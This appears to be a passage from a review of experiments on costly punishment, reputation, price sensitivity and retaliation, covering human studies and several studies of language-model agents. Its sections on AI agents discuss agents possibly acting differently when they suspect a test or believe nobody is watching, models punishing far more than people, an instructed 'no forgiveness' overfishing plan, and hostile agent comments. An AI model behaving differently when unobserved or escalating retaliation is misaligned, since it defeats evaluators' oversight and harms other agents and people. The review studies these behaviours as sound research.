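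Suppose there are 100 trustworthy and 100 exploitative Signallers. A Chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 from an exploitative one, so accepting everyone would lose money. If punishing is cheap for 40 of the trustworthy and 10 of the exploitative Signallers, and only they punish, the totals for Choosers are:

- Accepting the punishers: 40 × 1 − 10 × 2 = 20
- Accepting everyone else: 60 × 1 − 90 × 2 = −120

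Choosers should therefore accept only punishers. This makes punishing worthwhile for anyone who loses little by doing it, even if they gain nothing else.

Punishment is a weaker signal of trustworthiness when Choosers can also see who helps others. Helping should reveal more than punishing, because helpers, like trustworthy partners, give something up to benefit someone else, while a punisher may just be spiteful. Suppose 80 of the trustworthy Signallers and 10 of the exploitative ones lose little by helping. That leaves 20 trustworthy and 90 exploitative Signallers who don't help. If the same proportions as before lose little by punishing, 8 of these 20 and 9 of these 90 could still punish. Accepting those 17 would bring Choosers 8 × 1 − 9 × 2 = −10, so punishing no longer makes up for failing to help. Helpers are worth accepting whether or not they punish, so Signallers have no reason to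 use punishment as a signal.

Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions online with about 1,200 pairs of people. Signallers could share money, punish someone who had refused to share, or do both with different people. A Chooser who knew what the Signaller had done then decided how much money to send them. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

| | Could only punish | Could do both | Could only help |
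|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra share sent to punishers | +16 points | +4 points | – |
| Extra share returned by punishers | +8 points | −0.3 points | – |
| Signallers who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra share sent to helpers | – | +37 points | +39 points |
| Extra share returned by helpers | – | +22 points | +25 points |

When people could punish but not help, those who punished looked more trustworthy and were. When people could also help, fewer punished, and those who did returned no more money than those who didn't. The option to punish didn't reduce helping, so people weren't simply dividing their effort between punishing and helping. These results fit the model, but the experimenters did not vary or measure how much different people lose by punishing in the long run, so the model's main assumption remains untested.

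Krasnow describes a hypothesis that bystanders punish to deter people from mistreating the bystanders themselves. If so, observers might just learn not to cheat the punisher. Jordan and colleagues checked this by replacing the trust game with an ultimatum game, in which it makes sense to offer more to people who would reject a low offer out of anger. Choosers offered punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 in the trust game, so they evidently saw punishment mostly as a sign of trustworthiness.

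Punishing doesn't always improve a reputation. Jordan and colleagues cite an experiment by Barclay (2006) in which observers could also see who had helped, and punishing had little effect on trust. In another, by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), people could both punish and help, and punishers were no more trustworthy than others. The model predicts such cases, but they also limit how much it can explain, because people in daily life often know whether someone is helpful, so punishing may earn little extra trust.

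The model also covers only punishment of selfish people. An audience can encourage antisocial punishment too, as it did when players in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment competed to be chosen by an observer.

### Habits that persist in private

Reputation may affect even punishment that nobody sees. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that checking for observers takes effort and can make a person look calculating, so people may do better to act by default as if someone were watching. People with this habit should punish less in private when they can also help, because punishing is then a weaker signal if anyone sees it.

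Participants in their online experiments could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from someone who had refused to share. In some versions, the experiment ended after this choice. In others, a stranger learned what the participant had done and then decided how much money to trust them with.

| Share who punished | Could only punish | Could also help |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation not at stake (6,076 people) | 32% | 27% |
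| Reputation at stake (3,422 people) | 39% | 30% |

The chance to help reduced private punishment by about 5 percentage points. One alternative explanation is that people who have just refused to share feel hypocritical about punishing someone else for it. To test this, Jordan and Rand later gave participants from one experiment another chance to help. People who helped then would probably have helped earlier too, so hypocrisy should not have held them back from punishing. Among these people, the earlier chance to help had significantly reduced anger at the selfish player but had not significantly reduced punishment. Hypocrisy could therefore still explain at least part of the drop in punishment.

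Jordan and Rand also expected people who think carefully to notice that nobody was watching. They measured careful thinking with questions about the rules and, for many participants, maths problems that have tempting wrong answers. In private, the chance to help significantly reduced punishment only among low scorers. When reputation was at stake, it did so among high scorers too. Concern for reputation therefore looks like a habit that careful thinkers can override in private. But the direct test of whether the two patterns differed was significant on only one of four measures, so the evidence for this part of the theory is weak.

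### What remains without an audience

In Kurzban and colleagues' experiment, 42 percent of the students paid something to punish, using sealed envelopes. If they believed in the procedure, reputation can't have been a deliberate motive. In Jordan and Rand's experiments, 32 percent punished when it had no reputational consequences and 39 percent when it did. This comparison is rough because only some of the experiments included both versions. The private version was also less private than a sealed envelope, since the researchers could read each answer, though not link it to a name. The men in Crockett and colleagues' study paid to punish even when the target would never find out about the punishment.

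Jordan and Rand could explain all of this as habit, but their theory is hard to refute because it predicts punishment both with and without an audience. The best evidence for it has to come from narrower predictions, such as the effect of being able to help, which was small in private. A simpler reading is that many people care a little about punishing selfishness and pay more to do it when it also makes them look good.

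Victims may need an audience less than bystanders do. Kurzban and colleagues describe a bargaining experiment by Bolton and Zwick (1995) in which players could reject an unfair split at a cost to themselves. Hiding their decisions from the experimenter made little difference to what they chose. The contrast fits the idea that victims, unlike bystanders, have a private grievance, but it is only suggestive because the two studies used different games and sums of money.

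### A simulation with language-model agents

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used GPT-4o agents to simulate Jordan and colleagues' experiment. Each agent saw a player keep all of $10 and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. At first, every agent punished. To get the variation found among people, the researchers had to give the agents personas, which are descriptions of an invented person's background and personality. They also had to prompt the agents to consider what kind of person their partner was. Choosers sent punishers more money than non-punishers only after these changes, and the difference was 9 percentage points, compared with 16 among people.

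Cross and colleagues then told some agents that their next partner would learn about their decision and told others that it would stay private. Punishment was more common in the public condition (64.8 percent) than in the private one (48.9 percent). They report a sample of 400 agents, but their test statistic fits about 400 per condition better.

Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to reputation and most of the remaining punishment to a genuine wish to enforce fairness. This is a prediction about people, which they propose testing on human participants. The rates depend on the personas, and more selfish personas would probably have punished less. GPT-4o may also have learned about the original experiment from its training data. The direction of the prediction is plausible, since Kurzban and colleagues had already found it among students. The size is much less certain, because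 the share of punishers rose by 25 points in Kurzban and colleagues' most public condition but by roughly 7 in Jordan and Rand's experiments.

The simulation is also weak evidence about how GPT-4o would behave as an agent in its own right. Without personas, it always punished, so an audience could not have raised the rate. The 16-point difference comes from GPT-4o playing invented people.

### Varying the audience for an AI agent

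An AI agent can have several audiences, and they may want different things from it. An experimenter can test which audiences affect its decision to punish by changing only the prompt's description of observers and keeping the game, the price of punishing and the target the same.

| Audience | What the prompt states | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | The other agents will see the choice before they pick partners | Punishing could win or lose partners |
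| Users | The person the agent works for will see the choice | The agent may want to look fair, or avoid looking aggressive |
| Developers | The company that trains the agent will review the choice | The review could affect later training or use |
| No stated observer | Nothing about who will see the choice | The agent falls back on its own assumptions |

Each version should include both a free rider and a cooperator as possible targets. An agent that punishes free riders more when peers are choosing partners may be trying to look trustworthy. An agent that takes tokens from cooperators only when the prompt mentions no observer is more worrying, because a test with an obvious audience would not detect this behavior.

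Telling an agent who is watching can also suggest which choice is right. An agent told that its developers will review its choice may conclude that they want restraint. Researchers can learn more by varying what the audience can do as well as what it can see. For example, peers could see the choice in both versions of an experiment but pick partners in only one. If the agent punishes more only when peers can pick partners, it is probably responding to the chance of being picked and not just to being seen.

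Privacy is harder to create for a language model than for a person. The students in Kurzban and colleagues' experiment could drop the envelope into the bin themselves, but a model usually has only the prompt to go on. A promise of privacy in the prompt is normally false, because the experimenter records the output, and the promise may itself make the model more likely to treat the situation as a test. A model that does this has a possible audience in every version. If it punishes free riders in 40 percent of runs with each of the four audiences, being watched may have no effect on it, or it may be responding as if researchers are watching every time.

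Experimenters can make an agent less likely to suspect a test by building the choice into ordinary work. Several agents could share a computing budget, and each could give up some of its own share to cut another's. Experimenters can also look for mentions of testing in the agent's written reasoning, or ask about it in a separate copy of the conversation. If the agent punishes equally often whether or not it shows signs of suspicion, then suspicion probably has little effect on how often it punishes. But an agent can suspect a test without writing so, and asking about it can plant the idea. The version with no stated observer therefore shows how the agent behaves when nobody mentions an audience, which may differ from how it would behave if it were sure nobody was watching.

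## Do people and language models punish less when it costs more?

Besides changing who is watching, experimenters can change how much the punisher has to pay. The price of punishment is the punisher's cost divided by the damage to the target, so if one token removes three, the price is one third. A demand curve gives the amount of damage people buy at each price. Suppose Anna, who gave 20 tokens, can punish Dora, who gave nothing, at three different prices:

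| Price | Damage Anna buys | Tokens Anna spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 1.00 | 4 | 4 |

Economists summarise such a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the damage bought divided by the percentage change in the price. It's best to calculate each percentage from the midpoint of the two values, because the elasticity is then the same whether the price rises or falls between them. When the price rises from 0.25 to 0.50, an increase of 67 percent, the damage falls by 29 percent, so the elasticity is −0.43. From 0.50 to 1.00, it is −1.15.

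When the elasticity is between 0 and −1, demand is inelastic, so spending rises with the price. Anna spends more at 0.50 than at 0.25 even though she does less damage. Counting only the tokens a punisher spends can therefore misrepresent how they respond to price.

### How people respond

In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) had 216 students play five rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. Nobody met the same person twice. In each round, the computer randomly gave each player one of five prices for punishing others, and players knew only their own price. The prices ranged from 0 to 0.30 in some sessions, from 0.30 to 0.70 in others, and from 0 to 1.20 in the rest.

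| Price | Average damage bought per group member | Average spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.62 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

As the price of punishment rose 24-fold, from 0.05 to 1.20, the damage fell by about 80 percent, so demand was inelastic over this range. The price still had a significant effect after Anderson and Putterman controlled for how little the target had given.

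The researchers wanted to know whether people punish in anger without considering the cost, or weigh the cost as they would when buying ordinary goods. The results favour the second view, but they don't rule out anger, since angry people can also consider cost.

The rounds with free punishment are a good test of spite, because a selfish player is indifferent to punishing when it costs nothing, but even a slightly spiteful player should deduct as much as possible from everyone. Players deducted nothing in 127 of the 288 decisions at a price of zero. When they did deduct, they mainly targeted free riders.

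Some players also punished at a price of 1.20, where they lost more than the target did. This happened in 23 of 144 decisions. Inequity aversion can't explain 17 of those 23 cases, because the target had given no more than the punisher, so the deduction could only create or widen a gap in earnings.

Players varied widely around these averages. Anderson and Putterman estimated that 31 percent of the students almost never punished. Another 47 percent responded to both the price and free riding, and also punished slightly more when the target gave well above the average. The remaining 22 percent punished in two-thirds of their decisions and, when they had to pay, mostly ignored how much the target had given. Even these players bought less punishment when the price was higher.

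*The demand for punishment* (Carpenter, 2006) used a wider range of prices. In the experiment, 72 students played 15 rounds in groups of four that changed every round, and each could punish only one other member. Removing one token from that member cost the punisher 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 tokens. The price changed every three rounds, rising over time in half of the sessions and falling in the other half. In the last three rounds of the sessions with rising prices, when the price was 4 tokens, nobody punished.

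Carpenter first estimated the price elasticity of punishment at −1.22. The estimate shrank to −0.79 when he controlled for how much the punisher and the target had contributed, among other things, which means that a 1 percent rise in price reduced punishment by about 0.8 percent. People kept buying punishment even though it did not make its targets contribute more in this experiment, which suggests that they weren't paying only to change behaviour.

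### Is antisocial punishment more sensitive to price?

In Falk and colleagues' experiment, defectors punished cooperators only when punishing cost them less than it took from the target. Cooperators punished defectors almost as often when the two amounts were equal as when punishment was cheaper.

Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied both the cost to the punisher and the damage to the target. Their participants were not only students, and cooperation collapsed under some of the conditions. According to Sylwester and colleagues, the antisocial share of punishment acts fell from 28 percent when punishing cost a third of the damage it did to 13 percent when it cost three times the damage. Antisocial punishment therefore seems to have fallen more steeply than other punishment as the cost rose, although some of the difference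 could come from groups having fewer generous members to punish when cooperation collapsed.

Anderson and Putterman's results look different. People targeted the group's highest contributor, or someone tied for highest, in 22.7 percent of the punishments that cost something and in about 24 percent of the free ones, calculated from the paper's totals. Having to pay evidently deterred people from punishing top contributors about as much as it deterred them from punishing anyone else. This comparison is crude because it treats a price of 0.05 the same as a price of 1.20.

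Carpenter estimated separate elasticities for different types of player:

| Type of player | Number of players | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders who punished cooperators | 4 | −0.03 |
| Free riders who punished free riders | 23 | −1.03 |
| Cooperators who punished free riders | 22 | −0.34 |

The first row comes from four people who punished in only 12 of 56 decisions, so it is almost worthless as evidence that antisocial punishers ignore the price. In the other two rows, which are more informative, free riders who punished each other were more sensitive to price than cooperators who punished free riders, though the evidence for this difference is only moderately strong. Many of the free riders' punishments would count as antisocial under the broad definition.

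Antisocial punishment probably falls at least as much as other punishment when the price rises, but it doesn't always disappear. In Anderson and Putterman's experiment, the target had given more than the punisher in six of the 23 cases of punishment at a price of 1.20.

### Four language models and a thousand people

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with 4,068 AI agents, 1,017 on each of four language models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent had a persona that copied one participant's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires.

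Each person or agent was a bystander in 60 rounds, with new players every time. One player divided 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping 16 to 20. The bystander had 10 points and could accept the division or pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The cost varied from 0 to 9 points.

People punished more when the division was less equal, and less when punishing cost more. Raising the cost by about three points cut their odds of punishing by more than half. All four models punished more than people did. At an average cost and an average division, o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times as high as people's. This means that if people punished half the time, o3-mini would punish about 92 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the odds were about 35 and 45 times as high as for people.

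The models punished much more often when the division was 16:14 than when it was 15:15, and their punishment stayed high as divisions became more unequal. In a 16:14 division, the recipient gets only one point less than an equal share, but punishment destroys all 16 of the divider's points. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as a rule that any unfairness calls for punishment.

To compare the influence of cost and emotion, the researchers trained one classifier for people and one for each model. Each classifier used the unfairness of the division, the cost of punishing, and the bystander's reported feelings to predict whether the bystander would punish. The researchers then measured how strongly each factor affected the predictions. A negative number in the table means that a higher cost made punishment less likely, and a positive number means the opposite.

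| Bystanders | Influence of cost | Influence of reported emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.14 | 0.08 |

GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. It also reported negative feelings after equal divisions, so it may have misunderstood the task. The other models punished less at higher costs but gave cost less weight than people did. These weights aren't elasticities, and if a model punishes nearly every unfair division, its punishment rate can't vary much with cost or any other factor.

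The reasoning models were closer to people than the other two. Liu and colleagues compare this to child development, with newer models learning to balance emotion against cost. But o3-mini, the model closest to people, was released before both of the DeepSeek versions they tested. The difference may have more to do with reasoning than with release date, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

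### The effect of asking about feelings

In the main experiment, people and agents rated their feelings before and after each decision. When Liu and colleagues removed these questions, the agents punished less. Asking about feelings also made people punish more, but the effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. People who did simple sums on the same kind of grid used for the ratings did not punish significantly more than before, so the extra punishment probably came from the emotional content of the question.

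The researchers conclude that the models use something like emotions to make decisions. But a model that has just written down a strongly negative feeling may simply tend to choose an action consistent with it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Either way, the questions about feelings make the models' demand for punishment harder to interpret. They also made punishment less sensitive to cost, so some of the models' apparent indifference to price came from how the researchers measured it. An agent sharing a computing budget with others wouldn't usually have to rate its outrage before each decision.

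The human data also have a weakness. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost a participant only about one US cent. People might have responded more strongly to price if more money had been at stake.

### Five models in a similar task

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same game with 54 people and 104 agents with invented personalities. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of them also worked on *Outraged AI*, so this study is not a fully independent check.

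DeepSeek-V3 again punished unfair divisions often, largely regardless of cost. Llama also punished often and distinguished less between cheap and expensive punishment, or between mild and severe unfairness. Qwen rarely punished at all. The two GPT models behaved most like people, who punished less as the cost rose.

This result is surprising because in *Outraged AI*, GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two studies used different personas and prompt wording, and either could explain the difference. Price sensitivity may therefore not be a fixed property of a model.

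The prompt may also have produced some of the strictness. Zhou and colleagues called the agent "the judge" and told it that an equal division might be fair and that other divisions were "not absolutely fair". They also asked for emotion ratings before each choice. An agent could reasonably interpret these instructions as a request to punish every unequal division. The newest model in either study dates from May 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

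Agents can also respond to unfairness by withdrawing help, which saves them time or money. In another part of the study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents rated their willingness to volunteer or donate. Their ratings fell by 25 to 32 percent after they missed out on a promised reward for volunteering, and by 19 to 23 percent after a policy required the same donation from rich and poor. A test that offers only costly punishment can miss this kind of negative reciprocity.

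### What a flat demand curve can mean

Suppose an agent punishes a 20:10 division in 95 percent of rounds, whether punishing costs it 1 point or 9. Its demand curve for punishment is flat, but we can't tell why. It may follow a rigid rule that unfairness deserves punishment. It may be so hostile to unfair dividers that hurting them is worth 9 points. Or it may not value points at all, so losing 9 matters no more to it than losing 1.

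Knowing why an agent punishes helps predict what it will do elsewhere. An agent that follows a rule may not punish anyone who divides equally, while a hostile agent may look for other ways to do harm. An agent that doesn't value points might punish much less when punishing uses up something it needs for its task.

In *Outraged AI*, the hostility wouldn't have to be extreme to motivate punishment. Paying 9 points to remove 16 is worthwhile for anyone who values each point the divider loses at more than 0.56 of a point of their own. The bystander also still finishes ahead after paying, with 1 point against the divider's zero. But general spite is a poor explanation, because the models mostly spared dividers who had shared equally.

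Some evidence suggests that money influences models less than it influences people. Zhou and colleagues offered models rewards for helping, donating and other good deeds. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reliably became more willing to do all of them, and even these two responded less than people did.

Measuring how much the agent pays to help at the same prices would be the most useful addition. In some rounds, the agent could pay 5 of its 10 points to take 20, 5 or 1 points from an unfair divider. In others, the same payment would give 20, 5 or 1 points to the recipient. The table shows what to expect if the hostile agent cares twice as much about the divider's loss as about its own loss.

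| Reason for the flat curve | Pays 5 points to punish | Pays 5 points to help |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | Whether it removes 20, 5 or 1 | Less often as the gift shrinks |
| Strong hostility | If it removes 20 or 5, but not 1 | Less often as the gift shrinks, if at all |
| Points mean nothing | Whether it removes 20, 5 or 1 | Whatever the size of the gift |

An agent might also seem indifferent to points because it follows a rigid rule about helping. To rule this out, experimenters could include a purchase that neither harms nor helps anyone and check whether the agent buys less of it when the price goes up.

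## What happens when the punished can strike back?

Punishers pay for each point they assign, and they can lose more if the target punishes them in return, which experimenters call counter-punishment. In most of the experiments described so far, players couldn't see who had punished them, so a cooperator could punish a free rider with little risk of retaliation. Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them.

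### One more stage

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game. Players learned how many punishment points each group member had assigned to them and could assign points back, but only to the people who had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without any punishment.

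An earlier version of the study, Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, describes sessions with 84 students in Britain. Sixty played ten rounds without punishment and ten with both punishment and counter-punishment. The other 24 were a comparison group who could punish but not counter-punish.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | No punishment | Punishment only | Punishment and counter-punishment |
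|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.6 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.8 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Partners, all rounds | 3.5 | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Partners, final round | 0.1 | 12.5 | about 3 |

The paper gives an average of 3.8 for Strangers with counter-punishment, but the mean of its three session averages is 5.0. By either figure, the increase over no punishment was small.

Strangers punished back after 25 percent of punishments, and Partners after 30 percent. When Partners punished back, 85 percent of the time they assigned at least as many points as they had received. According to the 2008 version, players responded partly for strategic reasons and partly from a desire to reciprocate, so both deterrence and revenge seem to have mattered.

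Since most punishments went unanswered, retaliation alone can't explain why cooperation failed. Nikiforakis argues that the threat of retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish. His participants punished less often than Fehr and Gächter's did, even though they had more free riding to punish. Punishment was also less effective, with only about 30 percent of punished players giving more in the next round, compared with 78 percent of Fehr and Gächter's Strangers and 89 percent of their Partners. Perhaps punished players saw how rarely cooperators punished and expected cooperation to collapse anyway.

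There were only six groups of Partners, and they varied a lot. In one, a single player assigned 77 points without raising the group's contributions. In another, four players who started with similar contributions kept them up for most of the ten rounds.

### Punishing people who don't punish

A second chance to punish could also help cooperation if players use it against contributors who leave the punishing to others. Nikiforakis's experiment did not allow this. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, allowed it in only some versions of their game.

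In the experiment, 120 students in Rennes played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, and players got new labels each round. All groups except the baseline could punish at least twice per round, and the versions of the experiment differed in what players learned between chances to punish.

| Version | What players learned about earlier punishment | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing, with only one chance to punish | 15.5 |
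| No Revenge | Who had punished the others | 16.2 |
| Full Information | Who had punished whom | 10.6 |
| Revenge Only | Who had punished them | 7.2 |
| Six-Stage | Who had punished whom, with five chances to punish | 9.9 |

Knowing who had punished them lowered players' contributions by 8.3 tokens when they didn't know who had punished the others, and by 5.6 tokens when they did. Knowing who had punished the others raised contributions by 0.7 tokens when players didn't know who had punished them, and by 3.4 tokens when they did, but neither increase was significant.

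Players punished those who had punished less than average, who then tended to punish more in the next round. But in the Revenge Only version, players who had punished more than average reduced their punishment in the next round by about half a point for each point of retaliation they received. With only six groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from punishing non-punishers, but it does suggest that the harm from retaliation is larger.

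### Feuds

In the Six-Stage version, players each assigned 4.1 punishment points per round, compared with 1.5 in the baseline. They earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe a feud from the third round. Player A contributed 12 tokens, D contributed nothing, and the other two contributed 8 and 12. A assigned D 5 punishment points, and D assigned 1 back. A then assigned 3 more, D 2, and A another 2. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from the contribution stage, so D lost all 32.8 tokens and A lost 6.2 of 20.8. A also spent 15 tokens on punishing D, and D spent 3 on punishing A. Counting only the points between these two players, A ended with −0.4 tokens and D with −3.

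Players assigned more points in the last punishment stage than in any of the previous three. The researchers suspect that some were waiting until nobody could respond.

*In Broad Daylight* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) reviews other experiments, including one by Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in which players could keep exchanging deductions before contributing again. The danger of a feud led players to punish less often or more harshly. Both responses make sense because a player who expects retaliation can either hold back or try to take so much at once that the target has too little left to respond.

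The review also cites *Normative conflict and feuds*, by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012). A normative conflict is a disagreement about which rule is fair. Suppose one player gets 0.6 tokens back for each token in the pot, while the others get 0.4. Some may think everyone should give the same amount, and others that everyone should earn the same amount. Suppose the first player gives as much as the others, and they deduct points from him for not giving more. They may think they are enforcing a norm, while he may see an unprovoked attack and retaliate.

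Bystanders can face retaliation too. According to Kamei and Putterman, fear of it deterred people from punishing strangers in field experiments, including the one with litterers at a railway station. But bystanders may provoke less retaliation than victims. *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment* reports a laboratory experiment in which a victim's punishment was 66 percent more likely to trigger retaliation than the same punishment by a bystander. If targets retaliated against 15 percent of bystanders, for example, they would retaliate against about 25 percent of victims. Survey respondents were more likely to suspect victims of ulterior motives such as revenge, which may explain the difference. This is a reason to leave punishment to bystanders, although they tend to spend less on it.

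### When fuller information helps

Players in Nikiforakis's experiment knew who had punished them but not whether that person also punished others, so they could easily mistake norm enforcement for a personal attack. Kamei and Putterman tested whether fuller information would help in an experiment with 324 Brown University students, who stayed in the same groups of four for 15 rounds.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Knew only who had punished them | Knew who had punished whom |
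|---|---|---|
| Comparison groups, who knew neither | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Extra punishment stage, no record of earlier rounds | 10.3 | 14.9 |
| Extra punishment stage, with a record | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| No extra stage, so retaliation had to wait a round | 16.5 | 16.7 |

The 10.3 figure nearly replicates the earlier results, though the difference from the comparison groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.08). When players knew who had punished whom and also saw a record of past behaviour, the extra stage significantly raised both contributions and earnings. They gave 18.3 tokens and earned 29.5, compared with 14.0 and 25.5 in the comparison groups.

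Third parties rarely punished people for failing to punish or for punishing cooperators, so such punishment is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the versions differed in whom punished players retaliated against. In the most successful version, players retaliated against only 5.6 percent of punishments by someone who had contributed more than they had. For each point they received, they sent back about 15 times as many points when the punishment was antisocial as when it was not. In the version with the lowest contributions, they sent back fewer points per point received for antisocial punishment than for other punishment.

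Kamei and Putterman suspect that fuller information helped players see which punishments the group considered legitimate. That's plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of information, because players who knew who had punished whom also kept the same identification numbers throughout and could punish anyone in the extra stage. The others could punish only their own punishers. Only nine groups played the most successful version.

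It's also unclear why full information helped at Brown but not in Rennes, where contributions were lower with it than in the baseline. One difference is that the Rennes students got new labels every round, so a player who punished unfairly could not carry a bad reputation into the next round. In the longer feud experiments, players also saw who had punished whom, but this did not raise contributions. Kamei and Putterman suggest that having to contribute again between punishments gives people time to cool off.

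Communication may also help people cooperate when the punished can retaliate. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* found higher contributions and earnings when players with fixed identifiers could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. Cooperation was no lower than in earlier experiments without counter-punishment.

### The retaliation rate

The retaliation rate, r, is the number of points a player sends back, on average, for each point received. Suppose two players have the same r. The first point draws r points in return, those draw r × r points, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is:

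1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

When each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, every point destroys 4 tokens.

| Retaliation rate | Total points from one initial point | Tokens destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 |

If r is 1 or more, the exchange continues until someone runs out of tokens. Two players who start with 32 tokens each and always return one point will exchange 16 points and end up with nothing. At r = 2, the points go 1, 2, 4, 8, and the fourth move takes everything the first player has left.

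Two players may also have different rates. If A sends the first point and the product of the two rates is below 1, the total is (1 + r_B)/(1 − r_A × r_B). For example, if A's rate is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, the product is 0.75, and one point from A leads to 10 points in all before the feud dies out. Two players like B would fight until one of them ran out of tokens. Testing B only against mild opponents could miss this danger. This matters for AI agents because a company may run many copies of the same model.

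The human averages for r are well below 1. In Nikiforakis's experiment, players answered 25 to 30 percent of punishments, often with the same number of points, so r was probably around 0.3. In the Revenge Only version in Rennes, players assigned an average of 0.73 points each in the first punishment stage and 0.38 in the second. Even if all the points in the second stage were retaliation, r would be only 0.52.

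A retaliation rate (r) of 0.3 implies only 1.4 points in total for each initial point, yet cooperation still collapsed. The rate measures how far a feud goes once it starts, but not the effect of fear. If cooperators stop punishing because they expect retaliation, there are no feuds, but free riders go unpunished.

An average can also hide a few players who retaliate heavily. If nine out of ten players never retaliate and the tenth sends back three points for each one received, the average is 0.3. But two players like the tenth would still escalate against each other until both were ruined.

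### Do AI agents escalate?

The largest set of observations comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment while humans watch. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of activity from 148,000 agents, including more than 3 million comments. They used a small OpenAI model to label posts and comments as hostile if they openly attacked another agent.

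Most hostile comments got no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents tend to disengage instead of escalating. But almost two-thirds of all posts on Moltbook received no comments, and only 0.5 percent of conversations included replies to replies. An agent that ignores an insult may just be doing what agents on Moltbook usually do. To show that agents avoid conflict, the researchers would need to compare replies to hostile comments with replies to friendly ones.

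Hostility also tended to cluster:

| Share of later comments that were hostile | After a non-hostile start | After a hostile start |
|---|---|---|
| Start is the post itself | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| Start is the first comment | 11.1% | 25.9% |

The researchers call this contagion, and it could be, but a divisive topic could also provoke both the first hostile message and the later ones. These figures aren't a retaliation rate either, because they don't show whether the agent under attack was the one that responded. Posting a hostile comment also requires little sacrifice, whereas players must pay to assign deduction points. And some of the hostility may have come from people, since Feng and colleagues cite research that traced many of Moltbook's viral episodes to humans.

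Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a more direct form of retaliation in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, but they instructed an agent to carry it out. Four agents shared a resource such as a fish stock for up to 12 turns, and the researchers gave one of them a plan, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, for uncooperative behaviour. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small GPT-5-series model, two Llama 3 models or two Mistral models.

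In one of the punishment plans, the agent takes 6 to 8 units a turn for six turns and warns the others not to exceed 8. In the plan's scenario, another agent then takes 15, and the punisher responds by taking 40 units every turn, with "no forgiveness". Over the remaining six turns, it would exceed the limit by a total of 192 units in response to an excess of 7, a ratio of about 27 to 1. Overfishing harms the innocent agents as well as the offender, and the punisher keeps the extra fish, so this ratio isn't a retaliation rate in the usual sense.

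In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, punishment was the least destructive of the six uncooperative behaviours. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute this to the agent punishing only after someone has taken too much. A threat of massive retaliation does little harm as long as nobody triggers it, but one violation, or one mistaken accusation, could ruin the group. The plans show that a model can write and follow a strategy with no way back to peace, but not that any of these models would choose one without being told to.

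*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports more calculating behaviour in agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. The agents played repeated market games in which they could earn more by holding back. When a rival stopped cooperating, the agents almost immediately stopped trying to raise everyone's earnings. In the final round, they stopped penalising rivals because doing so could no longer benefit them. This looks more like deterrence than revenge, but it isn't a test of counter-punishment because the rivals had not punished anyone. One of the prompts also told the agent to punish a rival who exploited it.

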